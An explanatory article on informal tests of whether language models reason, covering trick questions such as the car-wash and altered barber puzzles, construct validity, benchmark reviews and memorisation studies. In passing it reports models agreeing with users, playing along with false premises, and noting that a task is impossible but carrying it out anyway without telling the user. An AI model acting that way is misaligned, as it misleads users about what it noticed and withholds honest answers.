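# Informal tests of whether an AI model truly reasons, and why most of them cannot show it

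## What informal reasoning tests claim and what makes a test valid

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models' answers often read as if someone had thought the question through, and since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 people have disagreed about whether the models reason or only produce text that looks like reasoning. Many people test this themselves by giving a model a riddle, or a document with a mistake in it, and judging the model by its reply.

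In an informal test, someone asks a model a handful of questions and treats the answers as evidence of what it can do. The tester uses no controls or repeated trials and doesn't fix a scoring rule in advance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a study of how researchers measure these models, calls this method anecdotal because people ask some science or mathematics questions and come away with an impression.

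### From an answer to a verdict

One such test appeared in a forum post titled *Some tests of how much AI "understands" what it says*. It adapts a puzzle associated with Bertrand Russell, in which a barber shaves all the men in his village who do not shave themselves, and only those men. Does he shave himself? Either answer contradicts the description. The forum user removed the contradiction by stating that the barber shaves himself and also every other man who does not shave himself, so the question contains its own answer. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, replied with an account of Russell's paradox and concluded that no such barber could exist. The user then split the facts into two numbered statements, the first of which was that the barber shaves himself, and GPT-4 again responded with the paradox. After several more puzzles, the user concluded that the model understands "very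 little" of what it says.

In Search Engine Journal's *The 4-Step Test That Catches AI Errors Before They Shape Your Strategy*, Alexander Kesler, who runs the marketing firm INFUSE, tells marketing teams to restate a model's conclusion in their own words and ask the model to reassess it. If the model now makes a different claim, Kesler infers that the original was flawed. Next, the team gives the model the opposite premise and asks for an equally rigorous argument. If that argument is just as confident and well supported, Kesler infers that the original conclusion came from the prompt and not from the data. The team then uses a fresh chat and a colleague to look for weaknesses, and keeps a log of errors. Other tests are only a line or two long, such as the widely shared riddle about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

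All these tests rest on a chain of inference. The tester marks the model's answer right or wrong, treats the mark as a sign of some ability, such as keeping track of what a question states, and uses that ability to judge the model as a whole. Kesler does not judge the whole model, since the protocol covers one piece of output at a time, but still infers from a changed answer where the earlier answer came from.

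The barber answer is easy to mark, but the later steps are weak. With people, there is some basis for drawing a general verdict from one silly answer, because an adult who could not tell that a barber who shaves himself shaves himself would fail at almost everything else. Language models do not fail in that pattern. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models which excel in complex settings still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) presents this result alongside a long list of documented failures.

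The forum post is more careful than most tests of its kind. Its author notes that models can usually answer the bare question "Barber shaves himself. Does he shave himself?", so the failure has something to do with the resemblance to a famous puzzle. The author also ran an elevator puzzle many times and found that GPT-4 got it right about a third of the time. But the author dismisses improvement in advance, saying that if a later version handles such questions well, its makers have "updated the cheat sheet". No result could then change the verdict, because wrong answers count against the model and right answers are discounted.

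### Four families of test

Informal tests differ mainly in what the tester does to the question. The wording of a trick question resembles a familiar problem or invites a quick reply, but the stated facts call for a different answer. The barber and car wash questions are examples. Other testers put a false statement into a document or question, such as a contract end date that falls before the start date, and watch whether the model objects. A reframed dichotomy offers two options when the best answer is both, neither or something else ("Did sales fall because of the price or because of the website?"), and the tester hopes the model will refuse the choice. In the last kind of test, the tester asks the model to explain or defend an answer by requesting reasons, pushing back or, as in Kesler's protocol, asking for the opposite case.

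In a trick test, the wording suggests one response but the tester rewards another. A model can easily pass this kind of test without reasoning. For example, a model that objected to every document would object to every document with a planted error, and a model that rejected every either/or question would never accept a false dichotomy.

### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities in training, by predicting the next token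 across an enormous collection of writing.

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. It includes the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and standing instructions from the company that runs the product, which the user may never see. Two people who type the same riddle into two products may therefore be sending different prompts.

Most chat products pick each token partly at random, so one prompt can lead to different answers. Each sampled answer is a run. A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance. Lin (2027) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token and the answers hardly vary. Suppose that after the altered barber question a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an opening that leads into Russell's paradox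 and 0.4 to the word "Yes". If the program samples in proportion to those numbers, about six testers in ten will see the foolish reply about the paradox and four will see the sensible "Yes", all from the same model. At temperature zero, all ten will see the foolish reply.

The reply also depends on post-training, in which developers take a model already trained to predict text and adjust how it responds to people, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Lin notes that this can push a model to agree and to give plausible wrong answers instead of admitting uncertainty. So when a model doesn't mention a planted error, the cause may be post-training as much as a failure to detect the error. Another factor is thinking mode, a setting in which the model writes intermediate text before its answer and uses that text as further input. OpenAI introduced models trained for this with o1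 in 2024. The computation behind a single token has a fixed depth, however hard the problem, but writing intermediate steps lets the model do more work on harder problems.

### What "truly reasons" can mean

People who ask whether a model truly reasons may mean any of three things. In the behavioural sense, a model reasons if its answers depend on the relevant facts across many variations of a problem. Its answer should change correctly when a relevant fact changes, and stay the same when only the names or the order of the sentences change.

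In the process sense, a model reasons only if its answers come from the right kind of internal process. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives one account of that process. It separates reasoning from memorisation, which reproduces text the model has already seen, and from what it calls comprehension, which relies on learned associations. A model can use memorisation to name the fallacy of arguing from a lack of evidence, by recalling a definition. When asked where someone would go to be "where the people were", it can use comprehension to choose "populated areas", because the words go together. Reasoning, on this account, is a search. A problem x leads to an intermediate state s₁ = f₁(x), which leads to s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, until a stopping rule H(x, s) equals 1. Both the choice of each step and the number of steps depend on the results of earlier steps.

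All of these processes can yield the same correct answer. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. To solve the next one, the first model may have to search for a solution, while the second may only have to complete a practised pattern.

Reasoning in the understanding sense also requires that the words mean something to the system. John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the "Chinese Room", is about this requirement. In it, a man who knows only English produces fluent Chinese replies by mechanically following stored instructions, and readers are supposed to agree that he understands none of the Chinese.

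Testers easily switch between these senses. The forum user observed a failure of behaviour (the answer ignored a stated fact), attributed it to a process (the cheat sheet) and reported it as a lack of understanding.

### Block's machine

The best-known argument that behaviour cannot show what process produced it comes from the philosopher Ned Block. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. Block considers every conversation that two people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so there are a huge but finite number of these conversations. He imagines a large team of programmers recording all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded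 conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far.

The machine replies sensibly to anything by looking up its answers, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the cleverness belongs to the programmers. Block compares it with a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block claims only that some processes, such as looking everything up, rule out intelligence, and accepts that Martians who behaved as people do but processed information quite differently would still be intelligent.

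An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, the machine needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument targets a claim about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, objects instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, not the nature of its inner process. Even if that is right, it helps an informal tester very little, since the tester sees only a few lines of the behaviour.

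The size of the table matters more for practical testing than it did for Block. *Understanding AI* (2024) cites Drew McDermott's argument that the number of branches grows so fast that a human-like machine of this kind is at best a logical possibility. A lookup table therefore could not realistically get through a long, unpredictable conversation, but one with five entries could pass a test of five well-known riddles. Millière and Buckner compare this to a student finding the answer key online, and they propose treating the lookup table as a null hypothesis that evidence must rule out before anyone accepts a more interesting explanation. They think the evidence does rule it out for language models in general, because the models blend patterns into new text. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise finds the lookup view highly implausible in the cases it discusses. Solving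 an open mathematical problem is even stronger evidence against that view, since there was no recorded answer to find.

Many methods lie between a lookup table and a general method, though. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a report by the science journalist Ananya on models of the GPT-4 generation, describes how Nouha Dziri and colleagues checked the intermediate steps when models multiplied large numbers. Some final answers were right although the steps leading to them were completely wrong. Researchers also disagree about how newer models get their answers. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that they perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would.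 Both accept that the models get results, so a list of correct answers alone cannot settle their disagreement.

Trick questions, planted errors and reframed dichotomies can therefore provide evidence about reasoning in the behavioural sense, provided the tester varies the facts. A wrong answer to one altered barber puzzle shows only that the answer did not reflect the changed fact. To find out whether a model's answers depend on who shaves whom, the tester must also ask the original version and see whether the answer changes from "yes" to "that is a contradiction". Correct answers across a wide range of variations can make simple memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they cannot show which other process produced them.

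Asking a model to explain its answer does not reliably show how it reached that answer, because the explanation is more text produced in the same way. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out in Quanta Magazine that even the text a model writes before answering is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside it. Nwadike and colleagues suggest the stricter check of altering a step in the written reasoning that ought to matter and seeing whether the final answer changes. None of the four families of tests can show reasoning in the sense that requires understanding, because a system without understanding could in principle give all the same replies.

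### Performance and competence

A single answer can make a system look more or less capable than it is. Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on an occasion, from competence, what the person is able to do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Cheating lets a student perform well without competence, and panic can make a student who knows the material perform badly.

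A language model can have an ability and still fail a test of it, for instance because the test also demands an unrelated skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether models track English grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also checked directly which sentence the models gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the direct check, so some of them followed the grammar but did badly at answering questions about it.

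A model can also fail because it does too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. A tester who saw only the early answer would have concluded that the model lacked common sense.

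This defence risks making competence impossible to disprove, because any failure could be blamed on bad conditions. The glow-stick case avoids this problem because the researchers changed the condition and the same model got the same item right. Someone who excuses a foolish answer by saying that thinking mode was off should check that claim, which is easy to do.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that neither passing nor failing a single test proves whether a model has a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models almost exclusively to explain away success. They also warn against dismissing a model's method because people do not use it. A model that has learned a general way to add is competent at addition even if no human adds like that, whereas a model that has memorised a giant table of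 sums is not, because it cannot handle a new one.

### What makes a test valid

Reasoning and understanding are constructs, which are properties that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test result as a measure of the construct. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, give the example of puzzle games on LinkedIn that tell players they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The site may well have timed the puzzles accurately, but it has no reason to think that speed at sudoku measures who is smarter.

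Philosophers of psychology disagree about what construct validity is, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares three of their theories. The kinds of evidence for it are fairly standard, though, and a driving test can illustrate them. The test has face validity if it looks like a test of driving, as an hour on the road does but a quiz about engines doesn't. It has content validity if it covers the important parts of the skill, most of which a test made up entirely of parking would miss. It has convergent validity if its results agree with another measure of driving skill, such as instructors' ratings. It has discriminant validity if its results don't correlate with things they shouldn't. If they mainly track how well candidates understand the examiner's accent, the test is measuring something other than driving. It has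 predictive validity if its results predict later outcomes, for example if people who pass go on to have fewer accidents.

Informal tests usually have face validity and little more. The barber question looks like a test of reasoning because any attentive person can answer it. But it is a single item, so it covers almost none of the construct, and the forum user offers no evidence that models that fail it also misread contracts or medical notes. It may also measure the wrong thing, such as how strongly a model associates village barbers with Russell. According to Lin, published research often makes the same mistake of basing a psychological claim on surface plausibility, and validating a test on people does not make it valid for language models. Consistent results do not make a test valid either. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum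 reading every time and so reveals almost nothing about the water's temperature.

Failures of discriminant validity can go unnoticed for years. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which researchers proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense, uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In one pair, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker says either "I have to get it removed" or "I have to get it repaired". The model must identify what "it" refers to. Roofs get repaired far more often than trees do, so a model could score well from word associations alone. Ananya reports that Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this by giving the model RoBERTa nonsensical versions that people would not be expected to answer correctly. RoBERTa scored at least 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

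### Professional tests fall short too

Researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are large fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmarks avoid several faults of the informal test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how sound these benchmarks are. The team began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a small language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what its makers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed based on the scores.

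Reasoning was a frequent target, at 18.5 per cent of the benchmarks. Most of the articles (78.2 per cent) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the articles a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. About half (53.4 per cent) gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its target, and 32.4 per cent compared the models with people.

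The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its judgements also involve some discretion. When a second reviewer recoded 46 of the articles, the average agreement score was 0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Other reviewers could therefore arrive at different percentages, but the 16 per cent figure for basic statistics would probably stay low.

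High scores on such benchmarks do not always carry over to other tests of what sounds like the same ability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, scored 81.3 per cent on a well-known set of hard reasoning tasks, while tasks in small invented languages were difficult for the models in the study. The paper rejects the objection that the invented languages test some other skill, arguing that abstracting from meaning is a necessary part of much of what people call reasoning. If so, at least one of the two tests has a problem with convergent validity.

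Bean and colleagues examine one benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. It consists of school mathematics word problems, and its makers offered it as a probe of informal reasoning. The makers wrote new questions, had people check them, and reported results over several runs with standard deviations. Later tests with similar new problems still produced markedly lower scores, probably because the original questions were in the training data. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but say that extending claims to "logical reasoning" needs a clearer justification.

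## Trick questions and altered puzzles

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kevin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. Then he asked, "Should I walk or drive?" He should drive, because the car has to be there. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). Kevin's post about the exchange drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News.

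Kevin's four answers show that each product can get the question wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. If each product got it right half the time, all four would still fail together once in every sixteen attempts.

### From four answers to 530

Later that month, Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service, ran a larger trial of the question. Wunderlich describes it in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each of the 53 models, given no standing instructions, had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. In a single run, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk", typically citing the short distance and the fuel saved by walking.

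Two of the 11 correct answers came from Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro. In the reasoning field, both argued that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. Neither argument depended on the car having to be at the car wash. A later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, put the car wash 8,500 metres away, and 44 of 46 votes went to "drive". Amazon's Nova Lite chose it because such a long walk would be slow and tiring. That reasoning gives the wrong answer at 50 metres, so a tester who had asked only about 8,500 metres would have passed a model that had not recognised that the car must be at the car wash.

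Wunderlich then ran the question ten more times on every model. Five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. Sonar, which had passed the single run, wrote much the same essay about food production each time and always concluded "walk". GLM-4.7 had failed the single run but was right in six of the ten.

Wunderlich says the results "got worse" with repetition, which is true only if a model must answer correctly in all ten runs to pass. The published scores add up to 106 correct answers in 530 runs, or 20.0 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent on the single run. The extra runs showed which models were reliable and which had been lucky or unlucky the first time.

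Ten runs per model is still a small sample. A model that answers correctly 90 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten right, and a model that answers correctly 10 per cent of the time has the same chance of getting all ten wrong. Wunderlich therefore goes too far in concluding that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that scored zero. The 53 models are also not independent pieces of evidence. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, found that four GPT models with thinking mode off gave the same wrong answer word for word. Finally, all 530 runs used the same prompt, and a different prompt can change the result. Jo raised one Claude model's score from 0 to 20 out of 20 just by adding instructions and background.

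### What the 71.5 per cent measures

A common objection to the car-wash test was that people would fail it too. To check, Wunderlich had Rapidata, a company that collects human responses online, put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options. The correct answer, "drive", was chosen by 71.5 per cent of them. GPT-5 had been right in seven runs out of ten, so Wunderlich concluded that it was about as reliable as the average human.

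GPT-5's seven out of ten shows how much one system's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly, whereas the 71.5 per cent is the share of people who chose "drive" when each answered once. The human figure could mean that 7,150 people would always choose "drive" and 2,850 would always choose "walk", or that all 10,000 waver and choose "drive" about seven times in ten. The first seems much more likely for a question like this, and in that case none of them behaves like GPT-5. The most comparable figure for AI is the share of models that were right on one run, 11 out of 53, though that share depends on which models Opper happened to offer.

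The human figure is also much more precise, with a sampling error of about one percentage point for 10,000 respondents. Seven correct runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the near match with the human figure could easily be luck.

A person facing two buttons cannot ask whether the car is already at the car wash, or say that it depends. Some people may also press a button without reading carefully. If every attentive respondent chose "drive", 57 per cent of all respondents must have pressed at random to produce the observed result, which seems a lot. If only 20 per cent did, about 77 per cent of the attentive respondents chose "drive". A control question with an obvious answer would have helped to estimate the number of careless respondents, but Wunderlich describes none.

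Carelessness can also produce correct answers. Someone who drives everywhere would press "drive" without thinking about where the car needs to be. The models had to give reasons and the people did not, so there is no way to identify people who, like Sonar, chose the right answer for the wrong reasons. The baseline still undercuts Wunderlich's opening claim that any human "instinctively knows" the answer, at least for people answering quickly online.

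### Altered classics

The car-wash question was new, but many trick questions take a famous puzzle and change a detail. In the surgeon riddle, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "He's my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. An altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father and then asks who the surgeon is. A model that answers "his mother" has given the answer to the original riddle.

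Another favourite is the puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings, including one to bring the goat back. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) uses a version in which the boat has three separate, secure compartments, so the farmer can take everything across in one trip. If a model's answer still has the farmer bringing the goat back, it doesn't take the compartments into account.

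The economist Gary Smith ran a similar test with noughts and crosses, described in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. Smith told four chatbots about a new version of the game in which the grid is rotated 90 degrees to the right, which changes nothing because an empty grid looks the same after a quarter turn. He then asked whether rotating it right or left would be harder for expert players. Three chatbots chose left, and one of them, DeepSeek, explained that this would disrupt the experts' "muscle memory". The fourth, Gemini, chose neither direction but wrote that experienced players might need time to readjust. Smith concluded that the models do not understand the text they take in or produce.

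Readers of the blog got different results. One asked ChatGPT to be concise, and it replied that rotation in either direction "keeps the game identical". Another got an explanation of the grid's symmetry from o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model. A third objected that chatbots trained to be helpful will play along with a trick question, and the reply on the blog was that this was the whole point of the example. But playing along is a different fault from being unable to tell that the two games are the same. Smith's questions presupposed that the direction mattered, so the answers could not show which fault the chatbot had.

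Testers can also make mistakes when they alter a puzzle. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, used a river crossing in which N actors and their N agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The models solved none of the versions with more than five pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that a boat with room for k people, where k is 3 or less, can get everyone across only if N ≤ 2k − 1. The boat held three, so the limit was five pairs, and the larger versions had no solution.

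### Recall, capture or repair

A model might miss the change in an altered puzzle for at least three reasons. It may have recalled the answer to the familiar version. A prominent cue, such as a number or the general style of a riddle, may have led it to the wrong kind of answer. Or it may have treated the change as a typing mistake and answered the question it assumed the user meant. That assumption is often sensible, since most people who type something very close to a famous riddle probably do want the original.

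The best evidence for recall comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which paired 30 riddles with versions that had the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, without thinking mode. They got 84.9 per cent of the originals right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered versions. A group of 100 people, who each answered six questions, got 50.5 per cent of the originals right and 80.5 per cent of the altered versions.

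To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version.

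However, a model that remembers a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles, but Claude got only 35 per cent of the altered versions right and Gemini got 86 per cent. Gemini's higher score therefore wasn't due to knowing the riddles less well. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because the researchers excluded responses from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no remembered answer to repeat. A closer comparison would use people who know the originals by heart.

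Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested for recall in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by changing the setting of puzzles. They collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. One puzzle asks whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all end up the same colour, if two chameleons of different colours both turn the third colour when they meet. They cannot, and the proof takes some work. But if there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also moved the easy version to a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better in the new setting, so the models could often handle the logic when the setting didn't match the famous puzzle.

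This result suggests that the models could solve the easy problem, but it doesn't show whether a model given the altered puzzle recalls the famous answer or treats the wording as a mistake and restores the famous question. A story about football fans gives it neither a famous answer to recall nor a famous question to restore. A tester could separate the two explanations by stating that the unusual wording is deliberate and seeing whether the answer changes. The forum user who altered the barber puzzle came close to this by setting out the facts as numbered statements, which were hard to mistake for a typing error. GPT-4 still produced Russell's paradox.

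For the car-wash question, capture is the most plausible of the three explanations. In February 2026 there was no famous version for the models to recall, and the question contains nothing that looks like a typing mistake. In the paired experiments in *The Model Says Walk* (2026), hiding the distance moved all seven models towards "drive", which also supports capture.

An irrelevant number misled ChatGPT in 2023, when a journalist gave it an old puzzle for Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why*. Two missiles start 1,317 miles apart and fly towards each other at 9,000 and 21,000 miles per hour. How far apart are they one minute before they collide? Together they cover 500 miles a minute, so the answer is 500 miles. ChatGPT worked out the 500 and then subtracted it from 1,317. It corrected itself when the journalist said that the starting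 distance was irrelevant, but failed again when the journalist changed the missiles to boats and used different numbers.

### The car-wash failure on a larger scale

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) turned the car-wash failure into a benchmark of 1,145 items. It uses the term "salience bias" for a model's tendency to use prominent details, especially numbers, and overlook an unstated condition that makes the task impossible. The average item contains six distracting numbers. In one item, a shopper plans to pay for 280 yuan of groceries with amusement-park tokens and asks how much is due after a discount. The tokens are not money, so there is nothing to calculate. Other items involve a tool that cannot do the job, a setting in which the tool cannot work, or a plan to change the past.

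A model avoided the trap only if it identified the task as impossible and declined to do it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, at 54.8 per cent. Eight models scored below 30 per cent, and the lowest was MiniMax-M2.7, at 8.8 per cent.

These figures do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, as the researchers themselves say. While building the benchmark, they tested candidate items on four strong models, kept items that a model got wrong, and rewrote those that a model answered too easily. All four models were also among the 12 in the final test. Since the researchers chose some questions because those particular models had failed them, the benchmark is a poor way to rank models, though it is a good way to collect failures.

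The study also had no control items, meaning similar requests that were feasible. A bare refusal earned no credit, but a model that looked for an obstacle in every request could have scored very well. The proposed remedy was to tell the model to check first whether the task was possible. This raised the score of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent, but without control items it is unclear whether the model became better at spotting impossible tasks or just more likely to object to any task. The study had no human baseline either, so it is unclear how many people would start calculating the discount.

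In some replies, the model noted the problem and then did the calculation anyway. The paper reports that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 per cent of the time after recognising the trap, but that figure leaves out the replies where it recognised the trap and refused. With those included, the figure is at most about 62 per cent. That is still a striking failure, because a user who reads only the final plan would not know that the model had noticed the problem.

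The researchers also tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. They took the cases in which four models had noted the problem but complied, removed the story and the numbers, and asked whether the bare idea was feasible. More than 90 per cent of the answers were correct. Wu and colleagues conclude from this and similar results that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. But in these cases the models had already shown that they knew something was wrong. The researchers did not repeat the test on replies that raised no objection, where missing knowledge would be most likely.

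### How a viral question expires

A trick question is most informative when the model has not seen the answer. Once a question goes viral, people post it with the answer and an explanation of why models get it wrong. A model with web search can find these posts while answering, and developers may include them in the training data for later models.

*"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a discussion thread from 23 February 2026, provides some direct evidence of the search route. A user there asked Google Search's AI about a car-wash question that most AI systems got wrong, and the AI named the "Car Wash Test", quoted the question and explained the usual mistake. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, also attributes Gemini 3 Fast's success to finding the test online, but this is a guess based on the model's reply.

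Evidence for the training route is weaker. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". She gives no measurements, and Horrocks found in May 2026 that 21 of 51 new runs of a similar question failed outright. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". In May, it still called the question a riddle but stuck with "drive". Horrocks notes that DeepSeek updated the model in between and says the reason for the improvement is unknown. Each test was a single run, so chance could also explain it.

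A different answer in translation does not by itself show that a model memorised the original question. In a later Opper poll in English, Grok 4.1 Fast answered "drive", while in a French version on the same site it recommended walking. These were single answers, and the French poll had "yes" and "no" as its options, so the difference could come from chance or from the format.

Models can stop failing a particular test question while the underlying weakness remains, as the older case of "strawberry" shows. Models were notorious for miscounting the r's in that word, which Malek and colleagues described in 2025 as a recent but past failure. They asked seven models to count a single letter in short paragraphs. OpenAI's o1 got them all right, but the other six found the correct count for at most 30 per cent of the paragraphs, even with five attempts at each. In August 2025, soon after the release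 of GPT-5, users shared replies in which it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two.

The models may have memorised the answer for "strawberry" without learning to count, but these examples are weak evidence of that. Counting letters in a paragraph is a longer task than counting them in a word, and a shared screenshot of "blueberry" does not show how often the error occurred. The riddle experiment provides firmer evidence because it measured how well each model remembered each riddle and compared this with its answers to both versions. A similar check for the car-wash question would use a fresh equivalent, such as whether to walk or drive to a depot 80 metres away to return a hired van. If a model always gets the car-wash question right but gets the van question wrong, it has probably learned the answer to the first question without learning that the vehicle itself has to get there.

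### What one failure proves

Despite these problems, a single wrong answer is enough to refute a claim that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake. Kevin's assistants did recommend leaving the car at home. Chris Hay, also of IBM, said that the models that failed were typically small or had thinking mode switched off. That helps explain the failure, but anyone who uses the default setting still gets the bad advice.

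Danilevsky objects that trick questions can fool people too. The human baseline supports this, which is a good reason not to treat one failure as proof that a system cannot reason. But the failure still matters. A company that wants to use a model to plan deliveries needs to know that a prominent number can lead the model to a wrong answer, even if the same number would mislead some of the staff.

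Trick questions have also led researchers to faults that ordinary benchmarks were poorly designed to find. Benchmark makers usually look for harder questions as models improve, but altered puzzles showed that making a question easier could make models do worse. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) was inspired by viral failures such as "strawberry" and by the statistician Colin Fraser, who posted examples of models failing on slightly altered problems. The researchers turned 25 classic puzzles into 149 variations and tested 11 models, which were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variations. When a model gave an unexpected but logically valid answer, the researchers rewrote the puzzle to remove the ambiguity.

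## Planted errors and nonsense questions

Unlike an altered puzzle, a nonsense question has no right answer, so the right response is to object. People were testing language models this way before ChatGPT existed. In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker questioned GPT-3, a new OpenAI model that continued whatever text a user typed. As Lacker recounts in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but it also answered that a foot has two eyes and the sun has one. When Lacker asked how to "sporgle a morgle", its answer was to use a sporgle. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could hold a normal conversation but didn't quite know how to say that a question was nonsense.

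Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that GPT-3's answers depended entirely on the text before the conversation, because it continued the text as the AI in it would, whether or not the result was right. Cammarata wrote an introduction in which a "brilliant AI" answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 had told Lacker that there are three bonks in a quoit, but with the new introduction it answered the same question with "yo be real".

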